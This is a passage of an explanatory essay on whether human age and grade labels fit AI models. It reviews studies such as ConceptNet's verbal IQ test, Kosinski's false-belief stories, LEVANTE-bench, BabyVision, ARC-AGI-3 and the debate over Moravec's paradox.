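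The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They compared the performance of several families of models with human judgments of difficulty and found that tasks people consider easy are also easier for models. But at every level of difficulty, the larger models, which developers had also trained to follow instructions, made some mistakes that people checking their answers missed. For example, models of that time could often add 50-digit numbers and still get 3,913 plus 92 wrong.

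Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar examples from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the failures exist but not how common they are. Li and colleagues' results suggest that they have become rare on school and professional exams.

Agreement with human difficulty is stronger in the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) recorded these activations in 60 models as each processed problems. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict how hard each problem had been for people. On problems not used to fit the probe, the best rank correlations between predicted and human difficulty were 0.88 for American school mathematics contests and 0.81 for programming contests. Larger models generally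 gave better predictions.

The two researchers also tried to predict how hard grade-school word problems were for other language models, but reached only 0.58. So a model's activations contain more information about what people find difficult than about what models find difficult. Part of the gap may arise because grade-school problems vary less in difficulty than contest problems.

These correlations are much higher than the 0.28 that Li and colleagues got by asking models directly, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the probe learned from hundreds of problems with known human difficulty, while the models in the other study had no examples. Wang and colleagues also found that training on labeled questions helps. A small, older kind of language model trained on about a thousand of them judged difficulty better than any of the much larger GPT models. A correlation of 0.88 also doesn't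 mean that a model is more likely to fail the problems people find harder. A student may know that long division is harder than addition and still make a careless mistake when adding.

### Why a positive correlation does not give a model a grade

A correlation can be clearly positive and still leave many exceptions. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.39 between the difficulty of SAT mathematics questions for students and for models. If difficulties are roughly normally distributed, then for two questions picked at random, the one that is harder for students will also be harder for models about 63% of the time. For the medical exam, where they found a correlation of 0.13, the order agrees only 54% of the time, little better than chance. Even with a correlation of 0.88, the order would be reversed for about one pair in seven.

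The correlation also depends on how widely the questions range in difficulty. If a test runs from counting to calculus, most pairs of questions differ so much that the one that is harder for people will usually be harder for models too. Within eighth-grade mathematics the differences are much smaller, and other things can matter more, such as a question's wording or whether the model saw many similar questions in training. This is one reason why models can do worse overall on twelfth-grade questions than on fourth-grade ones, even though the official difficulty of a GRE question is a poor predictor of whether they will get it right.

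Someone relying on a label such as "eighth-grade level" needs to know how many mistakes the language model makes on questions that should be easy at that level. Suppose a pupil and a machine take the same eighth-grade test, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, and both get 18% wrong. The pupil's errors below follow the Rasch model with θ = 2.3. The machine's errors are invented, but they also rise with difficulty.

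| Questions | Share of all pupils who get them right | This pupil's errors | Machine's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Middling | 50% | 9% | 18% |
| Hard | 12% | 43% | 26% |
| All | 50% | 18% | 18% |

A researcher would correctly report that the questions people find hard are also hard for the machine. But a teacher who gave the machine 100 easy questions, expecting about one mistake, would see nine. If she trusted the grade label and stopped checking the easy answers, she would miss all nine. She would also underestimate the machine on hard questions, where it makes far fewer mistakes than the pupil.

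The label would still be good enough for some purposes. The machine's total score on one test would be a reasonable guide to its score on another with the same mix of questions. But a school that wanted to use the machine to mark homework or explain fractions would need to know its error rate on those tasks.

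## Children's cognitive tests given to machines

School exams mostly test what teachers have taught. Psychologists also have tests of how children's thinking develops with age, and researchers have given several to machines. These tests come with results from large groups of children, so a researcher can turn a machine's score into an age equivalent.

### ConceptNet's preschool IQ test

In July 2013 the University of Illinois at Chicago (UIC) announced one such result in a press release, *Computer smart as a 4-year-old*. The "computer" was ConceptNet 4, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of everyday facts. Volunteers on the web supplied the facts, and the database stored each one as two concepts linked by a relation, such as "a penguin is found at a zoo".

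Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues describe the experiment in full in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015). They used the verbal part of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence, a test for children aged four to seven. ConceptNet could not take the questions as a child hears them, so the researchers wrote almost 500 lines of code to turn each question into a search and return the best match. Each subtest has a scaled score, with an average of 10 for children of a given age and a standard deviation of 3. ConceptNet's scores, based on the norms for four-year-olds, varied widely between subtests.

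| Subtest | What the child has to do | ConceptNet's scaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Say what a word means | 13 |
| Similarities | Say what two things have in common | 13 |
| Information | State facts about everyday things | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | Work out a word from one to three clues | 7 |
| Comprehension | Explain, for example, why people shake hands | 7 |

A score of 13 is at about the 84th percentile and a score of 7 at about the 16th. Even the 7s slightly overstate the system's ability. It earned only three points on Word Reasoning and two on Comprehension, but four-year-olds also earn few points on these subtests.

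The verbal IQ uses three of the five subtests. With the standard three, ConceptNet's IQ was 100, average for a four-year-old. It would have scored at the 79th percentile with its three best subtests and at the 21st with its three worst. The test's rules allow examiners to use any of these combinations. Robert Sloan, one of the researchers, said in the press release that scores this uneven in a child "might be a symptom that something was wrong".

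The researchers also had to assume an age, because a deviation IQ depends on the test-taker's age and a database has none. They tried several, the youngest of which was four. ConceptNet's IQ was 100 at an assumed age of four, 88 at five and 72 at seven. "Four-year-old" is therefore a mental age by the usual definition.

Many of ConceptNet's wrong answers were unlike a child's. The real test questions are secret, but the researchers published examples from practice questions they had written. One gave three clues to the word "lion": the male has a mane, it lives in Africa, and it is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. Its answer to where food goes when you swallow it was a refrigerator. It answered "blue" to almost every question about color until the researchers wrote special code to prevent this.

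The scores also changed in ways a child's would not. An earlier release of ConceptNet scored 19 on Similarities, three standard deviations above the average four-year-old, but the next release, which had about 5% more concepts, scored 13.

Ohlsson and colleagues wrote that their results did not show that ConceptNet had a four-year-old's verbal abilities, and recommended the test as a way of comparing AI systems. Their 2013 conference paper had a less careful title, "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System". UIC published the news a second time under the headline *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old*, and Gizmodo ran an article denying that anyone had built an AI as smart as a four-year-old. Each of UIC's two headlines fits the results on some of the subtests.

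Age labels from different tests are even harder to compare. Ohlsson and colleagues mention a program from the 1960s that solved visual analogies about as well as pupils in grades 9 to 12. Taken literally, both labels together would mean that AI's mental age had fallen by about ten years in half a century.

### Kosinski's false-belief stories

Theory of mind is the ability to track what other people believe, want and know. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about someone who is mistaken. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside, and the child has to realize that Sam will expect chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away, and the child has to say where John will look for it.

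Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave language models 20 new stories of each kind, which research assistants had written so that the models could not have memorized them. He revised the study a month later and several times after that, and the ages he assigned to the models changed between versions. The journal PNAS published it in 2024 under the more cautious title *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*.

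| Version of the study | GPT-3 (January 2022) | GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 70%, age seven | 93%, age nine | Not tested |
| March 2023 | 70%, age six | 90%, age seven | 95%, no age given |
| Final version, 2024 | 5%, below age three | 20%, below age three | 75%, age six |

GPT-3.5's estimated mental age fell from nine to under three in about a year, although the model did not change. Some of the early changes came from how scores were matched to children's ages. The January 2022 model scored 70% in both February and March, but the matching age dropped from seven to six.

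Changes to the stories caused the larger drop. When Kosinski revised them after reviewers' comments, GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60%. He then added three control versions of each story in which the character knows the truth, for example because Sam opens the bag and looks. A model that always assumes the character is wrong will pass the original story and fail the controls. With the controls, GPT-3.5's score fell to 20%.

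"Below age three" may underrate GPT-3.5 as much as "nine" overrated it. In the final version, a model had to answer 16 questions correctly to get credit for one task, and Kosinski notes that studies of children are usually less strict. If a model's errors were independent, a score of 20% would mean that it answered about 90% of the individual questions correctly, and GPT-4's 75% would mean about 98%. The errors were probably not independent, so these figures are rough, but they show how much an age can depend on the scoring rule.

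*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (2026) still repeats the old age estimates, in a table that puts GPT-3.5 at the level of a nine-year-old and its successor, GPT-4, at the level of a six- or seven-year-old.

### Small changes to the stories

Soon after the first version appeared, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman changed details of two of Kosinski's stories so that the character would no longer be mistaken. Ullman (2023) reports eight such changes in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. GPT-3.5 got at least one question wrong on each altered story.

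When the bag was transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In the cat story, Ullman asked about Mark, who had moved the cat to the box. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket.

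The answers could also depend on details unrelated to beliefs. In the story with the transparent bag, the model correctly supplied "popcorn" to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating. Ullman had reported "chocolate" in an earlier draft, and he traced the difference to an extra space between two sentences.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred simple multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably not learned to multiply. He also thinks it is consistent to trust false-belief tests for children while doubting a machine that passes them, because we can consider how each probably reached the answer.

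Kosinski replied that Ullman had selected two of his 40 tasks, and that a few failures are weak evidence of how often a model fails. He added that a model might fail the story with the transparent bag because it doesn't understand transparency, even if it understands beliefs. He compared this to poor children who miss a question on an intelligence test because they have never heard of a regatta.

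Kosinski is right that eight examples cannot give a failure rate. But his own controls did, and the result supports Ullman's view of GPT-3.5. Once he added the controls, GPT-3.5 failed two-thirds of the tasks it had solved without them. Ignorance of transparency would not explain the mistake about Mark either. The results do not support the same view of GPT-4, which still solved 75% of the tasks with the controls in place.

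In their PNAS letter *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suspect that developers trained the newer models to solve false-belief tasks. They have no direct evidence, but suggest testing for such training with transparent containers and with stories that follow a very different pattern from the published ones. A model that had learned the published pattern would attribute false beliefs to characters who have none.

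By 2024 the basic stories had become too easy to separate the best models from adults. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false beliefs and indirect requests. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a comparison of 11 models with children aged seven to ten on harder stories, such as ones about what one character thinks another believes. Models trained to follow instructions could outperform the children.

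*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms for Divergence Detection* (2026) attributes models' success on one of these tests to general mechanisms for detecting a mismatch. If a cat is moved from a basket to a box, a photograph of it in the basket no longer matches its location, and noticing this doesn't require a theory of mind. A model that works this way could pass every false-belief story and still be poor at noticing that a customer is annoyed, so a mental age based on those stories would be a bad guide to its other social skills.

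### LEVANTE-bench

ConceptNet and Kosinski's models were each given an age based on a total score. Tan and colleagues instead compared machines and children on individual tasks, questions and mistakes. LEVANTE-bench included 1,547 children aged 5 to 12: 1,020 in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. Together they gave 309,108 answers, about 200 each.

All six tasks are multiple-choice, and most use pictures. Two test language by asking which picture matches a word or a sentence. The others cover mathematics, theory of mind, matrix reasoning (choosing the image that completes a pattern) and mental rotation (choosing which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third, rather than its mirror image).

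The researchers tested 19 open-weight models from the Gemma 4, InternVL 3.5, Qwen 3.5, SmolVLM 2 and TinyLLaVA families. The smallest would run on an ordinary laptop. They also tested three commercial models: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores do not measure what machines can do now.

Tasks that were harder for children also tended to be harder for models, and the match was closer for larger and more accurate models. Even the commercial models matched the children's pattern less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other. Compared with that pattern, the models were too good at vocabulary and far too bad at mental rotation, where all of them were close to guessing. With only six tasks, one or two such exceptions have a large effect on the correlation.

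Within a task, the correlations between question difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small, and only slightly higher for larger models. Children did relatively well on addition, while models did relatively well on multiplication and fractions. The hardest mathematics questions for models involved counting things in a picture, which children learn to do long before they learn fractions. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question in this analysis right, so there was no order of difficulty to compare with the children's.

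On theory-of-mind questions, children's accuracy varied depending on whether the question was about what had really happened, emotions or false beliefs. The models did about equally well on all three. Psychologists can estimate a child's developmental level partly from which of these question types the child has mastered, but they can't use this method on the models because their accuracy barely differs between types.

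**Which mistakes they make.** Two solvers can be equally accurate and choose different wrong answers. Tan and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ dᵢ ln(dᵢ / mᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the share of children who chose option i, and mᵢ is the share of runs in which the model chose it. D is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they move further apart. Suppose 60% of children choose the right answer to a question, 30% choose a tempting wrong one, and 5% choose each of the other two. Two imaginary models also get it right 60% of the time.

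| | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer | Third option | Fourth option | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% | |
| Model A | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Model B | 60% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 0.45 |

Model A mostly falls for the same wrong answer as the children, and model B for one that hardly any child would choose.

The researchers calculated D separately for children of different ability. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models answered most like the less able children, who were often younger, and larger models answered more like abler children. This pattern is the best evidence in any of these studies for describing a model by a child's age. It did not hold for vocabulary or matrix reasoning, where the match depended more on the particular model, or for mental rotation, where the models barely differed.

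A weakness of the measure is that most models answered each question only about ten times. If 5% of children choose an option that a model never chooses in its ten runs, that option alone adds about 1.2 to D, more than twice the total difference between the children and model B. Yet a model that would choose the option as often as the children do, 5% of the time, has a 60% chance of never choosing it in ten runs. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that more precise estimates would need many more runs.

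The title's question about a fifth-grader therefore has no single answer. GPT 5.3 would outscore almost any fifth-grader on these mathematics questions, but it did about as well as random guessing on mental rotation. Averaging the two results would misrepresent its ability in both areas.

### Performance and competence

A child or machine can have an ability and still score low on a test of it. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, what someone or something knows, and performance, what it does when tested. For example, babies stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their toys, apparently because they have poor control of their hands.

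Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot make the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Firestone concludes that, after such an experiment, it is safer to say that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

The wording of the instructions can lower a language model's score. In mathematics, the smallest Qwen model got 30% right with the standard wording, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When Tan and colleagues told it to reason step by step, it got 57%. The same instruction by itself cut the model's vocabulary score from 72% to 48%. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Hu and Frank have shown more generally that incidental demands of a task can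 hide what a model is able to do.

Mental rotation looks more like Nim's case. Tan and colleagues tried many wordings on several models, including three with extra training in spatial reasoning, and none reliably beat guessing. They point out that special-purpose vision networks can do the task very well, so the weakness is specific to this kind of model.

A test can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. With one wording, the three models with spatial training each scored 59% on mental rotation. That looks slightly better than chance, but a model could get the same score by favoring one answer position. LEVANTE-bench's questions are also public, so some models may have seen them in training.

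Strachan and colleagues found that scores on a single test can be too low for one model and too high for another. The test-taker has to judge whether a character has said something tactless without realizing it. GPT-4 did poorly, while LLaMA2, an older and generally weaker model, outperformed people. Follow-up questions showed that GPT-4 could make the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it. LLaMA2 may have tended to assume that characters did not know things, which is usually the right answer on this test. Converting the original scores to mental ages would have given LLaMA2 a higher age than GPT-4.

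## Moravec's paradox and visual puzzles that children solve

The models in LEVANTE-bench did relatively well at multiplication but had trouble counting things in a picture, which children learn years earlier. AI researchers often call such results examples of Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. If this were a reliable rule, a human label such as "PhD-level" would still be useful, because readers could expect a system that passes university exams to fail at what toddlers do, and plan around that.

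### What Moravec claimed

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He was comparing two groups of skills in the computers of his time. The passage doesn't imply that tasks always get easier for machines as the age at which humans can do them rises, so that a ten-year-old's tasks would be easier for a machine than a five-year-old's.

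Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for about a billion years, and the parts of the human brain that do this are highly developed. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People therefore see and walk so well that they don't notice how much is involved, while reasoning feels difficult because humans are new to it. In chess-playing robots, for example, choosing a good move turned out to be easier to automate than picking up the piece.

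Later writers generalized the claim, some more strongly than others. Luo, Li and Deng (2025) write in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* that tasks easy for people "could be" extremely difficult for machines and vice versa. Few people would dispute this, because it only requires that some such tasks exist. The popular slogan leaves out "could be" and so presents the pattern as a general rule.

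### Narayanan's objection

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test, he says, would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, and plot the two against each other. Each task would be easy for both, hard for both, or easy for only one. He thinks AI researchers mostly discuss the tasks that are easy for only one.

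Programmers solve thousands of problems that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright an image is, and these get little attention. Problems that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered ancient scripts, also get little attention because there is little progress to report. Soccer interests researchers because people show that it can be done and machines still struggle with it. Web search interests companies because it does something useful that people can't do themselves.

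The table below shows how this selection could create a paradox. The ratings are invented and run from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard).

| Task | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for AI | Do AI researchers discuss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a bright picture from a dark one | 1 | 1 | No |
| Playing tic-tac-toe | 2 | 1 | No |
| Playing soccer | 3 | 8 | Yes |
| Tying shoelaces | 2 | 7 | Yes |
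| Searching a billion web pages | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| Multiplying two 20-digit numbers | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Predicting stock prices | 9 | 9 | No |
| Reading an undeciphered script | 10 | 10 | No |

Across all eight tasks, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is about 0.3, so tasks that are harder for people tend to be a little harder for AI too. Across the four tasks that researchers discuss, the correlation is about −0.95. Someone who knew only those four would conclude that Moravec's paradox almost always holds.

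Narayanan's argument shows that the usual examples are poor evidence for a negative correlation, but it doesn't show what the correlation is. It may have no single value, because nobody has a list of all possible tasks. Adding to the table more tasks like tic-tac-toe and predicting stock prices would push the correlation toward 1, even if the abilities of people and machines stayed the same.

Narayanan's objection about selection is a smaller problem for age labels, because they only concern tasks that people of that age can do, and psychologists have been collecting those for over a century. The matrix and rotation puzzles in LEVANTE-bench are standard tests for people, so selection can't easily explain why all the models scored close to chance on mental rotation. The objection applies more strongly to tests built to challenge AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), for example, says an important characteristic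 of one series of puzzles is that they "remain hard for AI systems, yet easy for humans".

Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. Moravec's examples of successful machine reasoning included STRIPS, a 1970s program that planned how to stack blocks. Such programs worked in small worlds with complete rules, like chess, and failed quickly outside them. Reasoning about everyday life requires common sense, which supporters of the paradox consider hard for AI, so they end up treating reasoning as both easy and hard.

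Perception has also become much easier for machines. Around 2012, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, suddenly improved machines' ability to recognize objects in photographs. Most of the ideas behind it were older than Moravec's book, but researchers had lacked fast enough hardware, so a theory about the evolution of the brain could not have predicted when the improvement would happen.

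One part of the essay soon looked wrong. In January 2026 Narayanan called superhuman AI reasoning a myth and described reasoning that could replace human experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research as "still very much unsolved". Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that later that year the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

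But Narayanan had also suggested that machine reasoning may be limited mainly by a lack of quick, accurate feedback. A chess program gets feedback from the result of each game, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments. Progress in mathematics fits this suggestion well, because a computer can check a proof line by line. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle series, gives a similar account in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It thinks today's models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and their answers can be checked exactly. Neither condition depends on the age at which people learn to do the task.

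### BabyVision

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, tested models on visual skills that people develop early. They consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, chose about 100 typical pictures, and then collected around 4,000 similar ones from the internet. They left out pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote questions about the rest, and two experts had to agree on every answer.

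The final test, BabyVision, has 388 questions of 22 types. The test-taker might have to find two identical figures, follow a line through a tangle, count the blocks in a stack or work out how a folded piece of paper will look. Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree answered every question and got 94.1% right. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%. GPT-5.2 got 34.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%, and the best open-weight model got 22.2%. These were among the leading models at the end of 2025.

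The overall scores hide large differences between types of question:

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines Observation | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Logic Patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| 3D Views | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 3D Cube Unfold | 77.8% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| Maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Count 3D Blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Find the Same | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
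| Connect the Lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

Gemini scored 83.3% on one kind of line puzzle and 13.2% on another, so even a label as narrow as "good at following lines" would have been misleading. The adults found unfolding a cube hardest and never made a mistake counting blocks, but Gemini did twice as well at unfolding cubes as at counting blocks.

Chen and colleagues describe the models as having an "inverted profile of competence", because they do well on expert-level exams and badly on basic vision. Within BabyVision itself, however, the order is not inverted. Gemini also tended to do worse on the types that adults found harder, and the correlation between their scores across all 22 types works out at about 0.4. That figure is fragile, because the adults had perfect scores on nine types and the correlation falls to about 0.2 without Find the Same, but it remains positive.

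Chen and colleagues suspect that the models fail because they lose detail when they turn pictures into words. In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three trash bins. Gemini described the routes in words, switched to the wrong line at a crossing and mixed up two of the bins. A person would follow each line by eye or with a finger.

To see whether drawing the answers would help, the researchers adapted 280 of the questions for models that generate images. The best of these, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none of the three they tested solved any of the mazes. So the difficulty can't lie only in putting answers into words. But the comparison is loose, because the image generators were different models and the researchers graded their answers differently.

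BabyVision's best-known result is that most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. The comparison comes from a pilot study of 80 children at one school, 20 each at ages three, six, ten and twelve. The children had one 45-minute class period to answer 20 questions selected from the full test.

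Each of the 20 questions was worth five percentage points, so Gemini was about four questions behind the six-year-olds. Twenty questions also can't cover all 22 types. A selection with more of the line puzzles Gemini was good at and fewer blocks to count could have changed its position considerably.

The youngest children's scores may also reflect their patience as much as their eyesight. A three-year-old who loses interest halfway through will get a low score even if she could have solved the remaining puzzles. Firestone's distinction between performance and competence therefore applies to the children as well as the machines, and Gemini may have outscored three-year-olds without seeing as well as they do.

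Newer models have done much better on BabyVision. By November 2026, Qwen3.8-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a reported score of 82.0%. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on the model's release, says that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or model card, so it is hard to know what explains its results.

Even a carefully documented score of 82.0% could not be converted to an age, because no child has taken the full test. Suppose ten-year-olds average 80% on the 20-question version. If those 20 questions are easier than the rest, the same children might average 65% on all 388, and a model with 82.0% would be far ahead of them. If the 20 questions are harder, the children might average 90%, and the model would be behind. To find out, researchers would need to give the children more questions or publish the models' answers to the children's 20.

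### Core knowledge

Machines might be missing what psychologists call "core knowledge", the basic understanding of objects, actions, numbers, space and other people that children show very early. A baby a few months old, for example, expects a toy to still exist after someone hides it.

Luo, Li and Deng argue that children build later abilities on these early ones. A young child may think that a row of coins contains more coins after someone spreads it out. Learning that the number stays the same prepares the child for arithmetic. Language models learn everything from text by people who already had all these abilities, so a model can pick up a later ability without the earlier one. Luo, Li and Deng think this is why models fail at simple tasks, and why small changes to a difficult task can make them fail at that too.

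Their main evidence is a test that Yijiang Li and colleagues published in 2025. It adapts classic experiments with children into images and videos, and covers twelve abilities, from knowing that hidden objects still exist to using tools. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, came close to human performance at understanding people's intentions, which children usually can't do before six or seven. It failed badly at working out how a scene looks from another person's position, which some children can do at three. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones.

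Luo and colleagues also write that models "generally perform much better in simple abilities than complex ones". They probably meant the opposite, since this contradicts both their example and their argument. The ages also warrant some caution because they come from separate studies of children, and the age at which children pass a task can depend on how the researcher sets it up.

The weakness itself seems to be real and to have lasted. Imagining a scene from another position is a lot like mental rotation, which the newer models in LEVANTE-bench also failed at. This weakness would matter a lot in a robot that has to hand someone a cup, and much less in software that sorts invoices.

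### Games without instructions

The ARC tests are another attempt to measure reasoning that needs only core knowledge. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first one in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Models became good at these puzzles, so in March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games.

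Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid, using a few keys and clicks on cells. The player isn't told the rules or the aim. It has to work them out by exploring, then use what it learned in the early levels to solve the later ones. The designers allowed only objects, simple geometry and physics, and things that act with a purpose. They excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go".

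The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept the games that at least two of them finished. Many games had six or more successful players, but a typical person would fail some of them. The players came from many professions, so their results are an adult baseline. A small child may not be able to finish these games, even though core knowledge appears in infancy.

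The scoring is also stricter than a percentage suggests. For each level a model completes, its score is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a fairly efficient human player needed and a is the number the model needed. The foundation caps the ratio slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

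At release, the highest-scoring model was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using four times as many actions as a person, would score 1/15 × 1/16, or about 0.4%. Scores this low mean the models hardly ever got past the introductory level, which the designers had deliberately made easy.

There was already evidence that the models' problem was memory rather than a lack of core knowledge. Researchers at Duke University built a harness, the software that passes information between a model and a game, which let the model search its own history with code. On one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another, it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation concluded that the models could perceive the game well enough, at least in games where the right strategy helped.

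OpenAI found something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol finished all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

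These settings also make a large difference for the newest models. In the foundation's standard setup, a model carries only the notes it writes from one move to the next. In the provider adapter setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
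| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports the others. Faisal also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, the highest score on the standard setup.

The foundation prefers the standard setup for comparing models because it is the same for all of them, and expects a truly general system to cope with that setup. The adapter may be fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people who played these games did not lose their train of thought after each move.

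With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. Weaker models were still far behind. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, although Anthropic released them nine days apart.

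Success at these games has not carried over to every visual task. Humanity's Sixth Sense tests intuitive reasoning about images and videos. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test with 55.4%, and GPT-6 Astra had 53.6%. The reported score for people was 93.1%. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

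Narayanan's objection applies here, because Scale Labs says it designs evaluations to expose what models get wrong. Even so, a gap of about 40 points between GPT-6 Astra and ordinary people is hard to reconcile with assigning the model any single human level.

The difference may arise because a grid of colored cells is easy to write down exactly. GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes on the games in a kind of shorthand algebra, with coordinates for objects and short codes for planned moves. A tangle of curved lines or a video of a falling cup is harder to put into symbols. This fits Chen and colleagues' suspicion that models lose detail when they turn pictures into words, though nobody has tested it by giving the same puzzles in both forms.

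### Robots and movement

Moravec's comparison with a one-year-old also included mobility, which a test on a screen does not measure. Crawling over a pile of cushions or picking up an unfamiliar toy involves balance, touch and quick correction of mistakes, none of which BabyVision or ARC-AGI-3 requires.

Narayanan thinks some people are wrong to take comfort from the paradox and assume that robots will not threaten jobs or safety for a long time. Researchers cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until the breakthrough of 2012. He sees no reason why robotics could not improve just as suddenly, although he doesn't predict that it will.

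Self-driving cars are the closest thing to a test case in Narayanan's essay. Waymo began testing them on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Narayanan writes that they are already much safer than human drivers. Driving depends heavily on perception and movement, so by Moravec's reasoning it should be among the hardest things to automate. Yet most people can't legally drive until they have reached their late teens and taken lessons. An age scale would rate a self-driving car as at least sixteen, even if it could do nothing else that a sixteen-year-old can.

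The example is of limited use for judging household robots. A self-driving car moves on marked roads and has to avoid touching anything, while a robot that folds clothes or loads a dishwasher has to handle soft and breakable things it has never seen before. Narayanan gives no measurements of how well robots do such work.

### Scrambled more than inverted

On the children's tests LEVANTE-bench and BabyVision, models had a weak tendency to do worse on what people found harder. If they reversed the human order of difficulty, they would do better on those tasks. The clear reversals involve particular pairs of tasks, such as multiplication and counting, so the models' order is better described as scrambled than inverted.

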